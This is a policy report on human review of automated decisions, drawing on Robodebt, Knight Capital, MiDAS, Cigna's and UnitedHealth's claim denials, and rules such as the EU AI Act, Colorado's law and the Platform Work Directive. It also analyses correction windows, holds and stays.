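Australian law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, but the government's tax data covered longer periods. The scheme divided a person's income evenly across the fortnights of the year and compared the result with the benefits she had received.

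Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. A woman receives it for 13 fortnights while she earns nothing, then stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. She was entitled to every payment she received. But her income for the year is $26,000, which averaging treats as $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. That income would have entitled her to only $50 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a debt of $5,850.

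Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few people on benefits do. According to Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, about 500,000 people started receiving Newstart, an unemployment benefit, during 2015–16, and about 325,000 stopped. Before Robodebt, officials had used averaging only occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable, but the scheme applied it without those conditions.

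Officials had strong evidence of the problem before launch. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Social Services warned in legal advice in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not comply with the law. That year, the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% differed.

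The legal check and the test on past cases had therefore worked, but the warnings did not clearly reach the people who approved the scheme. After Social Services objected in January 2015, officials at Human Services edited a draft briefing for the minister to remove the references to averaging and to the need for a change in the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

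The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while a submission to that committee was being prepared. It also found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people referred to it.

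Correcting individual cases did not stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, rejected the use of averaging in several decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Human Services did not appeal these decisions or accept their reasoning. An appeal would have taken the cases to a higher tier of the tribunal, where they would have become public. By not appealing, the department could cancel one person's debt and keep sending notices to everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous tribunal decisions had struck down averaging while the scheme continued. Checking each debt for arithmetic errors would not have stopped the scheme either, because the arithmetic was correct.

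The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. By then the government had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, a figure that may include people who received a debt notice but never paid. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging.

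The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Instead, averaging continued for almost three more years.

Several recommendations in the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would make a known fault harder to hide. Proposals for new policies would state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. Agencies would publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and a public body would have the power to audit these systems. Agencies would also send tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues to senior officials, so that a successful appeal could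 lead the agency to correct the rule.

Robodebt is strong evidence that correcting individual cases cannot replace correcting the rule. It is much weaker evidence that approval works, since Cabinet approved this rule after officials had identified what was wrong with it. Green's second stage might have helped by giving outsiders a chance to ask how the scheme calculated income, but that would have depended on what the department chose to publish.

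### Knight Capital: when nobody can check each action

Some systems act too quickly for a person to review individual actions, so their safety depends largely on hard limits. On 1 August 2012, software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

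The software was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

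In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so when customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders.

The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. A person checking one trade every second, without a break, would have needed about 46 days to check them all.

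Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but staff generally did not read such messages. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's main monitoring tool did not show the limit or send alerts, so the person watching had to know the limit already.

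By the end, Knight held unintended positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, an automatic stop at that limit would have taken effect within about a second.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Technicians searched for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

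The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. The rule requires firms to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear mistaken or duplicated, but it does not require a person to approve each trade. Firms must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

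The SEC found that Knight's failings included the lack of a control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It also concluded that a simple check by a second person could have revealed the missed server. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight bore most of the loss itself and still did not connect its limits to its software. A benefits agency has less reason to build in limits voluntarily, because claimants bear most of the harm when it wrongly ends their support. This supports requiring limits by law, as the market access rule does. But a limit on adverse decisions is harder to define than a limit on money at risk, because an unusually high number of adverse decisions may be justified, for example when rising wages make more claimants ineligible.

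### Current duties in the EU and Canada

The EU's AI Act requires both system-level checks and people who can intervene. It classifies many systems that decide on public benefits, jobs, credit, and life or health insurance as high-risk. Under Article 9 of the Act as adopted in 2024, developers must manage a high-risk system's risks throughout its life and test it against measures they have set beforehand.

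Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment covers who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs. Deployers must notify the regulator of the results but do not need its approval, so Article 27 has no equivalent of Green's second stage.

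An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act may not cover simple formulas, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The invented agency's pay calculation and Robodebt's averaging would probably both fall outside the Act, even though both can do as much harm as a machine-learning model.

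Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is broader in that it includes rule-based software that federal departments use to make or support decisions about people. Before launch, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for peer review, explanation and human involvement. The 2021 version of the directive, which Green examined, required a person to make the final decision when a system was high-risk. Departments must also consult their lawyers and monitor results after launch. By contrast, Colorado dropped its planned annual impact assessments in 2026.

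There is little evidence that impact assessments lead organisations to change their systems. In Canada they at least affect the safeguards, since the visa software's moderate rating determined which reviews it needed. But the department answers the questions about its own system, and people who work in risk and compliance told Caetano and colleagues that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk. In Robodebt, officials responded to the early analysis by changing the proposal's wording but kept the method.

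Green's clearest examples of change came from public pressure. Several US jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition or predictive policing, and he says such successes required local campaigns that overcame resistance from agencies. A public list of the changes each assessment led to would make it easier to judge whether assessments work.

### What approval can miss

Approval can become mere paperwork, as it did at Knight. When the market access rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing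 that it should have said the controls did comply.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

Defenders of system-level review can reply that reading individual files becomes a formality too. An agency can also make approval more demanding by requiring approvers to see the test results and any legal advice against the proposal, and by having people outside the project write some of the tests. It can measure how well its rule reviewers do, as it does with officials who read files, by giving them a draft rule with a known fault and seeing whether they find it.

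Even a careful approval may not stay valid for long. Knight's old function became dangerous when someone moved a counter in another part of the program. A rule can also start to fail without any change to the code. If employers switch from monthly to four-weekly pay, a calculation that used to cause a handful of errors may begin to cause thousands. People may also change how they use the output, and Green cites evidence that judges who use algorithms have done so.

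The agency can address some of this by giving each approval an expiry date and repeating the tests at renewal. Old rules need this as much as new ones. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in February 2021 the Australian tribunal identified problems in how the benefits agency, Services Australia, was applying another income rule. The legal provision behind that rule had been in force from 2003 until December 2020.

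Strict approval can also delay corrections. If the invented agency takes three months to approve a fix for the payday rule, and the errors are spread evenly over the year, it makes another 750 while it waits. It would be sensible to let a single official immediately stop the software or narrow the cases it handles, but to require full approval before anyone restarts it or gives it more to do.

The objection that people who review rules never meet the unusual claimant is harder to answer. Reviewers can send foreseeable exceptions, such as people with several employers or incomplete records, to an official. Green's proposal would go further and keep software out of decisions that depend heavily on individual circumstances. But neither approach helps when nobody foresaw the circumstances and the data do not show them.

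The officials who approved HMRC's use of travel data could not have known about the mother who was in hospital when the records showed her taking a flight. But they could have required staff to contact every family before stopping a payment, which would have given her a chance to explain.

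## Correction windows: how long a decision can still be undone

A chance to explain helps a family only if the agency can act on the explanation in time. The correction window is the time between a decision and the point after which its harm can no longer be undone. For a review to help the person concerned, the following has to be true:

time to notice + time to ask + time to review + time to reverse < correction window

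Suppose the cleaner's support stops on day 0 and the agency's letter arrives on day 7. She finds her payslips, waits for an appointment with an advice charity and asks for a review on day 30. Her landlord evicts her on day 60, while the review is still under way. The review takes 45 days and ends in her favour, and the agency pays her five days later, on day 80.

The reviewer makes no mistake. For the review to finish in time, the cleaner would have had to request it within three days of getting the letter, or the agency would have had to complete it in under 25 days. A decision can also have several correction windows. She might owe a late fee after a week and have to borrow at high interest after a month, long before she loses the flat.

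### Which delays each kind of review shortens

If an official reviews every decision before it takes effect, the cleaner doesn't have to notice or ask for anything. If the review comes after the payment stops, she still doesn't have to ask, but she waits without the payment until the official reaches her file. Routing has the same effect for the cases it sends to a person and none for the rest.

An audit sample helps people outside the sample only after it reveals a common fault. If the invented agency audits every three months, an average of 45 days pass between a payday error and the next sample. The agency's thirteen officials then need about five weeks to reopen the 10,000 files in the faulty class, so the last families wait about 80 days even if the audit itself takes no time. The agency could make the wait much shorter by restoring everyone's payments first and checking the files afterwards.

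Reviewing the system's rules and limits can prevent the error and also lengthen the time available to correct it. If the rules require 30 days' warning before support ends, the cleaner's eviction moves from day 60 to day 90, and the same slow review finishes before it happens. Sometimes lengthening the window isn't practical, as at Knight Capital, where the losses built up within minutes.

### A hold and a stay in the same case

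A hold delays a decision's effect until someone has reviewed the decision. A stay suspends the effect once the affected person contests the decision. In the table, the official handling the hold also takes 45 days, and the agency needs five days to put a stay into effect and make the missed payment.

| Illustrative timeline | No pause | Hold | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Support stops | Support continues while the decision waits | Support stops |
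| Day 7 | Letter arrives | – | Letter arrives |
| Day 30 | She asks for a review | – | She asks for a review |
| Day 35 | – | – | Support resumes |
| Day 45 | – | Official finds the error and cancels the decision | – |
| Day 60 | Eviction | She is still at home | She is still at home |
| Day 75 | Review ends in her favour | – | Review ends in her favour |
| Day 80 | Agency pays her | – | – |

The stay works because it lets the review continue after the window closes. Only the letter, her request and the restart have to fit in the window, and they take 35 days. But if she doesn't ask until day 56, the stay comes too late.

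The claimant doesn't have to do anything to get the hold, but it saves her home only if the official catches the error. The weaker reviewers catch one payday error in ten. In the other nine cases, support ends on day 45, and the claimant has to notice and appeal like anyone else. An agency that relies on a hold therefore still needs a stay for claimants when the first reviewer misses an error in their case.

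An ordinary appeal that doesn't pause the decision is enough when a late payment repairs the harm, as it might for a small underpayment to someone with savings. Compensation can cover financial losses, such as late fees, interest and the cost of moving, but it doesn't give the claimant back a flat she has lost. She also has to prove her losses and get by until she is paid.

Stays also work better for decisions that take something away than for decisions that refuse to grant it. If an agency refuses a new application for benefits, suspending the refusal doesn't get the applicant any money. The agency would have to pay her provisionally, and an employer that had rejected a job applicant would have to keep the job open.

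### What waiting costs

Pausing decisions mostly benefits people whose decisions were wrong, but others pay for it. At the invented agency, 20,000 decisions a year go against claimants. Suppose 3,400 of these are wrong (the 3,000 payday errors and 400 isolated ones) and each decision cuts support by 500 a month. Pausing all 20,000 for 45 days would protect 3,400 people while they wait, but the agency would also pay about 12.5 million to the 16,600 people who weren't entitled to it.

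If one person in ten contests the decision and gets a 45-day stay, the agency pays about 1.2 million to people who weren't entitled, but protects only 340 of the 3,400 people wrongly treated. Both policies cost roughly 3,700 for each wrongly treated person they protect. People with wrong decisions are probably more likely to contest them, which would make the stay cheaper per person protected.

This money goes to low-income households rather than being lost, but the agency has to fund it and may try to reclaim it from people who have spent it. The best way to reduce the cost is to review faster. Cutting the hold to ten days lowers it from 12.5 million to about 2.8 million. An official needs 12 minutes for a file, so almost all of a 45-day review is queueing. The agency could shorten the queue by clearing its backlog once and then keeping up with new cases.

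Holding favourable decisions is much harder to justify. A family applying for support because it is about to lose its home gains nothing from a 45-day check that confirms it was eligible. Some harmful decisions are also urgent because they protect other people. A taxi platform that suspects a driver of assaulting a passenger can't sensibly keep sending him passengers for six weeks. It could suspend him at once, have a person examine the case within a day or two, and pay him for the lost time if the accusation turns out to be false.

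### A hearing before the loss or after it

The US Supreme Court faced this choice in two cases from the 1970s. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City gave welfare recipients at least seven days' notice before stopping their payments and let them object in writing, but it held a full hearing only after the payments stopped. The Court decided that the Constitution required a hearing first. Recipients had to be able to speak in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer if they had one, and an impartial official had to decide the case and give reasons.

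The Court's main reason was that stopping welfare could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that someone who has to look for food and money every day is less able to fight the decision. The loss itself therefore lengthens what this report calls the time to ask.

The Court accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people during the hearings and probably never recover the money. Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that governments would respond by investigating applicants much more thoroughly before paying them, so needy people would wait longer for their first payment. Any rule that makes payments hard to stop carries this risk, although an agency can reduce it by also setting a deadline for first decisions.

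Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

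These factors roughly match the earlier formula for routing a case to a person. The first is the loss from an error, the second combines the probability of an error with the reviewer's catch rate, and the third is the cost of the review. The Court reached a different result from *Goldberg* partly because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so it expected the average recipient to suffer less while waiting. It also thought that medical reports could settle most disputes without an in-person hearing. Recipients could already see the evidence and reply in writing before their benefits stopped. Anyone who later won received back payments.

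The weak point in this reasoning is how long a correction takes. The Court acknowledged that a recipient typically waited more than a year between losing benefits and getting a final decision after a hearing. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that George Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and had their furniture repossessed. The majority answered such objections by saying that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That may be a reasonable way to choose one rule for everybody, but an agency that can identify the people at risk of losing a home can apply a different rule to them.

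The cleaner's case falls between the two. Her support depends on need, as in *Goldberg*, but her payslips could settle the dispute without witnesses. A letter explaining how the software counted her pay might protect her about as well as a hearing, if it was sent before the money stopped and gave her a few weeks to reply.

American food assistance now works in a similar way. Under the federal SNAP rules, a household normally gets at least ten days' notice before its benefits fall. If it asks for a hearing within the notice period, its benefits usually continue at the old level, but it has to repay the difference if it loses. The cleaner didn't ask until 23 days after her letter arrived, so she would have missed a ten-day limit. The risk of repayment could also deter people who are unsure of their case.

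### Colorado's deadlines

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act gives private companies that deploy such technology 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the software's role in it, according to a bill summary from the Colorado General Assembly. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules the state adopted in November require a company to confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. They also give the company 15 days to answer a request for more information about the tool.

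These limits can add up to more than a tenant's correction window. A landlord that uses all 30 days for the notice and all 45 for the review takes 75 days, even if the tenant asks for the review on the day she gets the notice. If she takes 23 days to ask, as the cleaner did, the answer comes on day 98.

Pausing the adverse outcome would make the long review much less dangerous, but it is uncertain whether the adopted rules require this. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* of August 2026, had the same 10-day and 45-day limits. It also required companies to suspend an adverse outcome "where possible", both while they corrected personal data and while a person reviewed the decision. The National Law Review reports that the October draft included a pause during data correction. Staney's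 account of the adopted rules doesn't mention a pause, so it would be unsafe to rely on one without checking the final text. A pause limited to data correction wouldn't protect the cleaner, since she has no data to correct.

Under the August draft, irreversible harm did affect *whether* a person got a review, because the size and reversibility of the harm helped determine whether a review was commercially reasonable. If a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, a review was presumed reasonable unless the company could show that it was impossible or could not change the outcome. One example was a landlord who refused to renew a lease because the software had missed the fact that an investigation cleared the tenant of breaking the rules.

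But the draft gave that tenant the same 45-day deadline as a shopper refused a store credit card. It also set a deadline for the company's answer but none for restoring what the person had lost. The draft's own list of factors would have supported a shorter deadline for decisions that soon become irreversible.

Some smaller requirements in the draft would help people act sooner. If a company reduced or ended an existing subsidy, its notice had to give the date the change took effect, so the person would know roughly how long she had. If the company had two ways to send the notice, such as email and post, it had to use both. If someone phoned or wrote to ask how to use her rights, the company had to provide instructions within 24 hours.

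According to Staney, the adopted rules include a rebuttable presumption that an output influenced a decision if the company reviewed the output, so the deadlines should apply to many decisions in which a person took part. PYMNTS notes that the rules also expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. These decisions concern existing accounts, so a pause is usually practical. A lender can, for example, wait a few weeks before sending a debt to a collector.

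Enforcement offers little help while a decision can still be undone. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which gives individuals no new right to sue, and companies have 60 days to cure a violation. Even if the attorney general acted on the day of the decision, a tenant evicted on day 60 would lose her home before the cure period ended.

### Suspended platform workers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies such as Uber that assign work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Software may recommend a suspension but can't impose it, so the requirement works much like a hold.

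Article 11 requires the platform to give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it without delay, or pay adequate compensation if that is not possible. The platform must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which may include changing the software or no longer using it.

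Suppose a driver gets his reasons on day 0 and, like the cleaner, takes 23 days to ask for a review. The reply is due by day 37. If the platform needed another two weeks to restore his account, he would be working again by day 51, within a 60-day window. Under Colorado's limits, the notice alone could take until day 30.

The directive doesn't require the platform to reinstate the driver while it reviews his case, so he may lose several weeks' income. Staying the suspension would protect him better, but it would be dangerous when the suspension concerns passengers' safety. A manager who approves every suspension the software recommends would formally satisfy Article 10. The two-week reply and the duty to prevent repeats probably matter more, because they can still help when the first reviewer missed the mistake.

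### MiDAS: people who never saw the notice

Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015. It shows how the first two terms in the condition can make every later safeguard useless. When the software flagged possible fraud, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she had stopped using after finding work. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud by default.

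She then had 30 days to protest, but many people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. A fast appeal doesn't help someone who learns of the finding after the deadline. Some of the claims were several years old, so even people who saw the questionnaire might have had trouble finding the records to answer it.

Claimants could hardly afford the errors because Michigan could demand repayment of the benefits, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and 12% interest. At the highest penalty, someone accused of wrongly collecting $2,000 in benefits owed $10,000 before interest. Claimants who sued in federal court alleged that the software had averaged people's earnings to decide whether they had worked while claiming benefits, much as Robodebt did.

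Michigan stopped letting the software make fraud findings on its own in 2015. It later refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. The claimants in that case had nearly lost their right to sue because of another deadline. The state argued that the time to sue started when it issued the fraud notices, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it started only when the state took their money.

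Huq's error rates for MiDAS, 85% for the software alone and 44% when staff were involved, come from the state's own later review of its findings. The cases staff handled may also have been different, with more claimants who had answered the questionnaire and so given staff something to check. Staff involvement could mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look.

A rough calculation suggests that the cases did differ. If 85 of 100 fraud flags are wrong, staff keep all 15 correct ones, and 44% of their findings are still wrong, they make about 27 findings, 12 of them wrong. They must therefore have rejected about 73 of the 85 wrong flags, or 86%. That is far above the rate at which reviewers caught the harder errors in experiments, and it seems unlikely in an agency that still got 44% of its findings wrong. Staff probably caught some errors and also started with stronger cases.

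Rejecting a fraud finding doesn't always mean the claimant was entitled to the money, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake. The state also examined only people it had accused, so the comparison can't show how often either the software or the staff missed real fraud.

### Who contests a decision

Most people who could contest a decision don't. By the end of 2019, claimants had appealed about 9% of British decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, according to the Department for Work and Pensions. Tribunals had overturned about 5% of all these decisions. Claimants won roughly three-quarters of the cases that reached a hearing around that time.

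The three figures measure different things. The hearings don't show that the department got most of its decisions wrong, because the people who appealed were probably more likely than others to have a wrong decision. Some people with wrong decisions never appealed, so the 5% doesn't mean that the department got 95% of its decisions right. Appeals are also rare but often successful in US health insurance.

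The parties in *Mathews* had the same argument. The share of disability decisions reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted. The Court said neither figure was a satisfactory measure of fairness, particularly since claimants could add new evidence at each stage. A reversal may therefore mean that the first official misjudged the evidence she had, or that she didn't have evidence the claimant added later.

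The success rate of appeals can be very different from the error rate of decisions. Of the invented agency's 20,000 adverse decisions, 3,400 are wrong, an error rate of 17%. If 10% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 2% of the people with right ones, the tribunal receives 340 justified appeals and 332 unjustified ones. If it decides them all correctly, about 51% succeed, three times the error rate. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, the two rates would match.

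The agency sees the appeals but not why other people didn't appeal. They may not have opened the letter, may have assumed the computer was right, or may have been too busy looking for somewhere to live. The successful appeals show only that at least 340 of the 20,000 decisions (1.7%) were wrong. To estimate how many more were wrong, the agency needs to audit a sample of the decisions that people didn't appeal, preferably drawn while their correction windows are still open.

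## Health-insurance denials in the United States

American health insurers use all three kinds of review, and federal data show how many denials people appeal. Insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary. For many expensive services, the patient's doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment, called prior authorisation. A coverage denial is a refusal to pay some or all of the cost. It doesn't forbid the treatment, but a patient who can't afford to pay may have to go without it. An insurer can also stop paying during treatment or refuse the bill afterwards.

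Much of the evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%) of the prior authorization requests they decided in 2024.

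### Cigna: a doctor's signature on every denial

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed such denials in batches. Their account relies on internal documents and former employees, not on a court's finding.

Cigna kept a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. According to the reporting, software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and doctors rejected them without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about 10 seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. The same reviews would have taken 60,000 hours at the invented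 agency's rate of 12 minutes a file.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approved, so a denial rate can't be calculated from the 300,000 denials. Georgetown Law's *Declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices*, a list of lawsuits, showed *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* as ongoing in May 2025.

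The reporting also shows how the cost of a proper review can protect patients. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. It estimated that the change would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and it added the test. If each denial had needed a $200 review, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the estimated savings.

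Nick van Terheyden's case suggests that slower reviews might not have been enough. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Anyone tested for the first time would fail that condition. If Cigna applied it to everyone, this was a systematic error, and the second doctor repeated it. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor decided that it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

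### UnitedHealth: a predicted discharge date

nH Predict is software that helps insurers manage care after a hospital stay. It compares a patient with similar patients in millions of medical records and estimates what care she will need and for how long, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care for Medicare Advantage Patients*. The company behind it, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020 but also works for other insurers.

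One of these was Security Health Plan, which covered Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The software estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, the insurer concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone, and stopped paying. The health news site STAT described her case in an article on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. According to the extracts in Naked Capitalism's *Medicare Advantage Uses Algorithms to Block Care for Seniors* (2023), Security Health Plan said at the time that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. It later declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law, and naviHealth said it did not use the tool to decide coverage.

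According to STAT's reporting in *Denied by AI* (Online Journalism Awards), naviHealth set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and employees who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs. One percent of a 16.6-day stay is about four hours. The target applied to stays overall, so a long stay could offset a short one, but it would still have discouraged employees from giving many patients extra time. The companies told STAT that the algorithm was "merely a guide".

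UnitedHealth Group describes its review process more fully in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide each one under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the tool to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to stay, though the company says they choose the final dates themselves.

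If that account is right, the software could still affect how long patients stay. An insurer can refuse further care only when someone reviews the case, and the prediction influences when that happens. Patients and their advocates told KFF Health News that coverage often ended on the predicted date. This could be because the software effectively decides, or because doctors make their own decisions on dates the software suggested. It would help to know how often a review on the predicted date extends coverage, and whether coordinators who choose a later date for similar patients approve longer stays.

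### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit can settle

Patients and the families of deceased patients are suing UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, and want to represent everyone whose benefits it denied because of nH Predict. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs proceed with their claims that UnitedHealth breached its contract by breaking its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

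The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether the tool made the denials. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, which could be used to check STAT's account of the 1% target. But the company can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, so the case may reveal more about how staff used the tool's predictions than about whether those predictions were accurate.

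The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using the company naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both together, it is impossible to tell from the increase alone how much of it came from the software.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The parties were arguing in August 2026 over whether UnitedHealth had raised a new defence too late, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

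Even a final judgment would probably not show how many denials were wrong, because the surviving claims concern who made the decisions. UnitedHealth could win or lose regardless of how many denials were medically correct.

### Software may approve, but a clinician must deny

Some states have responded with a form of routing that lets software approve a request on its own but requires a clinician to make any denial on medical grounds. The texts of two such laws, AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) and the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), differ in how much else they require.

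| | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Who may deny care as medically unnecessary | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | The insurer's medical director |
| What the reviewer must do | Consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the medical history and the patient's circumstances | Review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on another source's recommendation |
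| What software may not do | Deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Not mentioned |
| Checks on the software | Periodic review by the insurer; open to state inspection | None |

California's law lets other staff approve requests, and its ban on decisions by software doesn't cover approvals. An earlier version of Arizona's bill would have barred AI from denying claims. Arizona's final law, in force since July 2026, doesn't mention AI. This is an advantage because the law covers a simple list like PXDX as readily as a machine-learning model.

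Arizona already required a medical director to sign every denial of prior authorisation on medical grounds before it required individual review of each denial, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* (2025). The individual-review requirement seems to rule out signing denials in batches. The state dropped the signature requirement in September 2025, but insurers must still record which director was responsible, as ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains. That record doesn't show whether the director read the file.

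The word "solely" could also allow a weak review. A medical director who reads a two-line summary and accepts the software's recommendation has arguably relied on something besides that recommendation. If the software has already approved the easy requests, she also knows that her queue contains only requests it did not approve, which may encourage automation bias. Neither law requires insurers to report how often clinicians reject the software's recommendation.

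These laws leave some errors without a clinician's review at the insurer:

- wrong approvals, which can expose a patient to a useless operation and raise costs for everyone;
- denials for reasons other than medical necessity, such as a service that the plan excludes;
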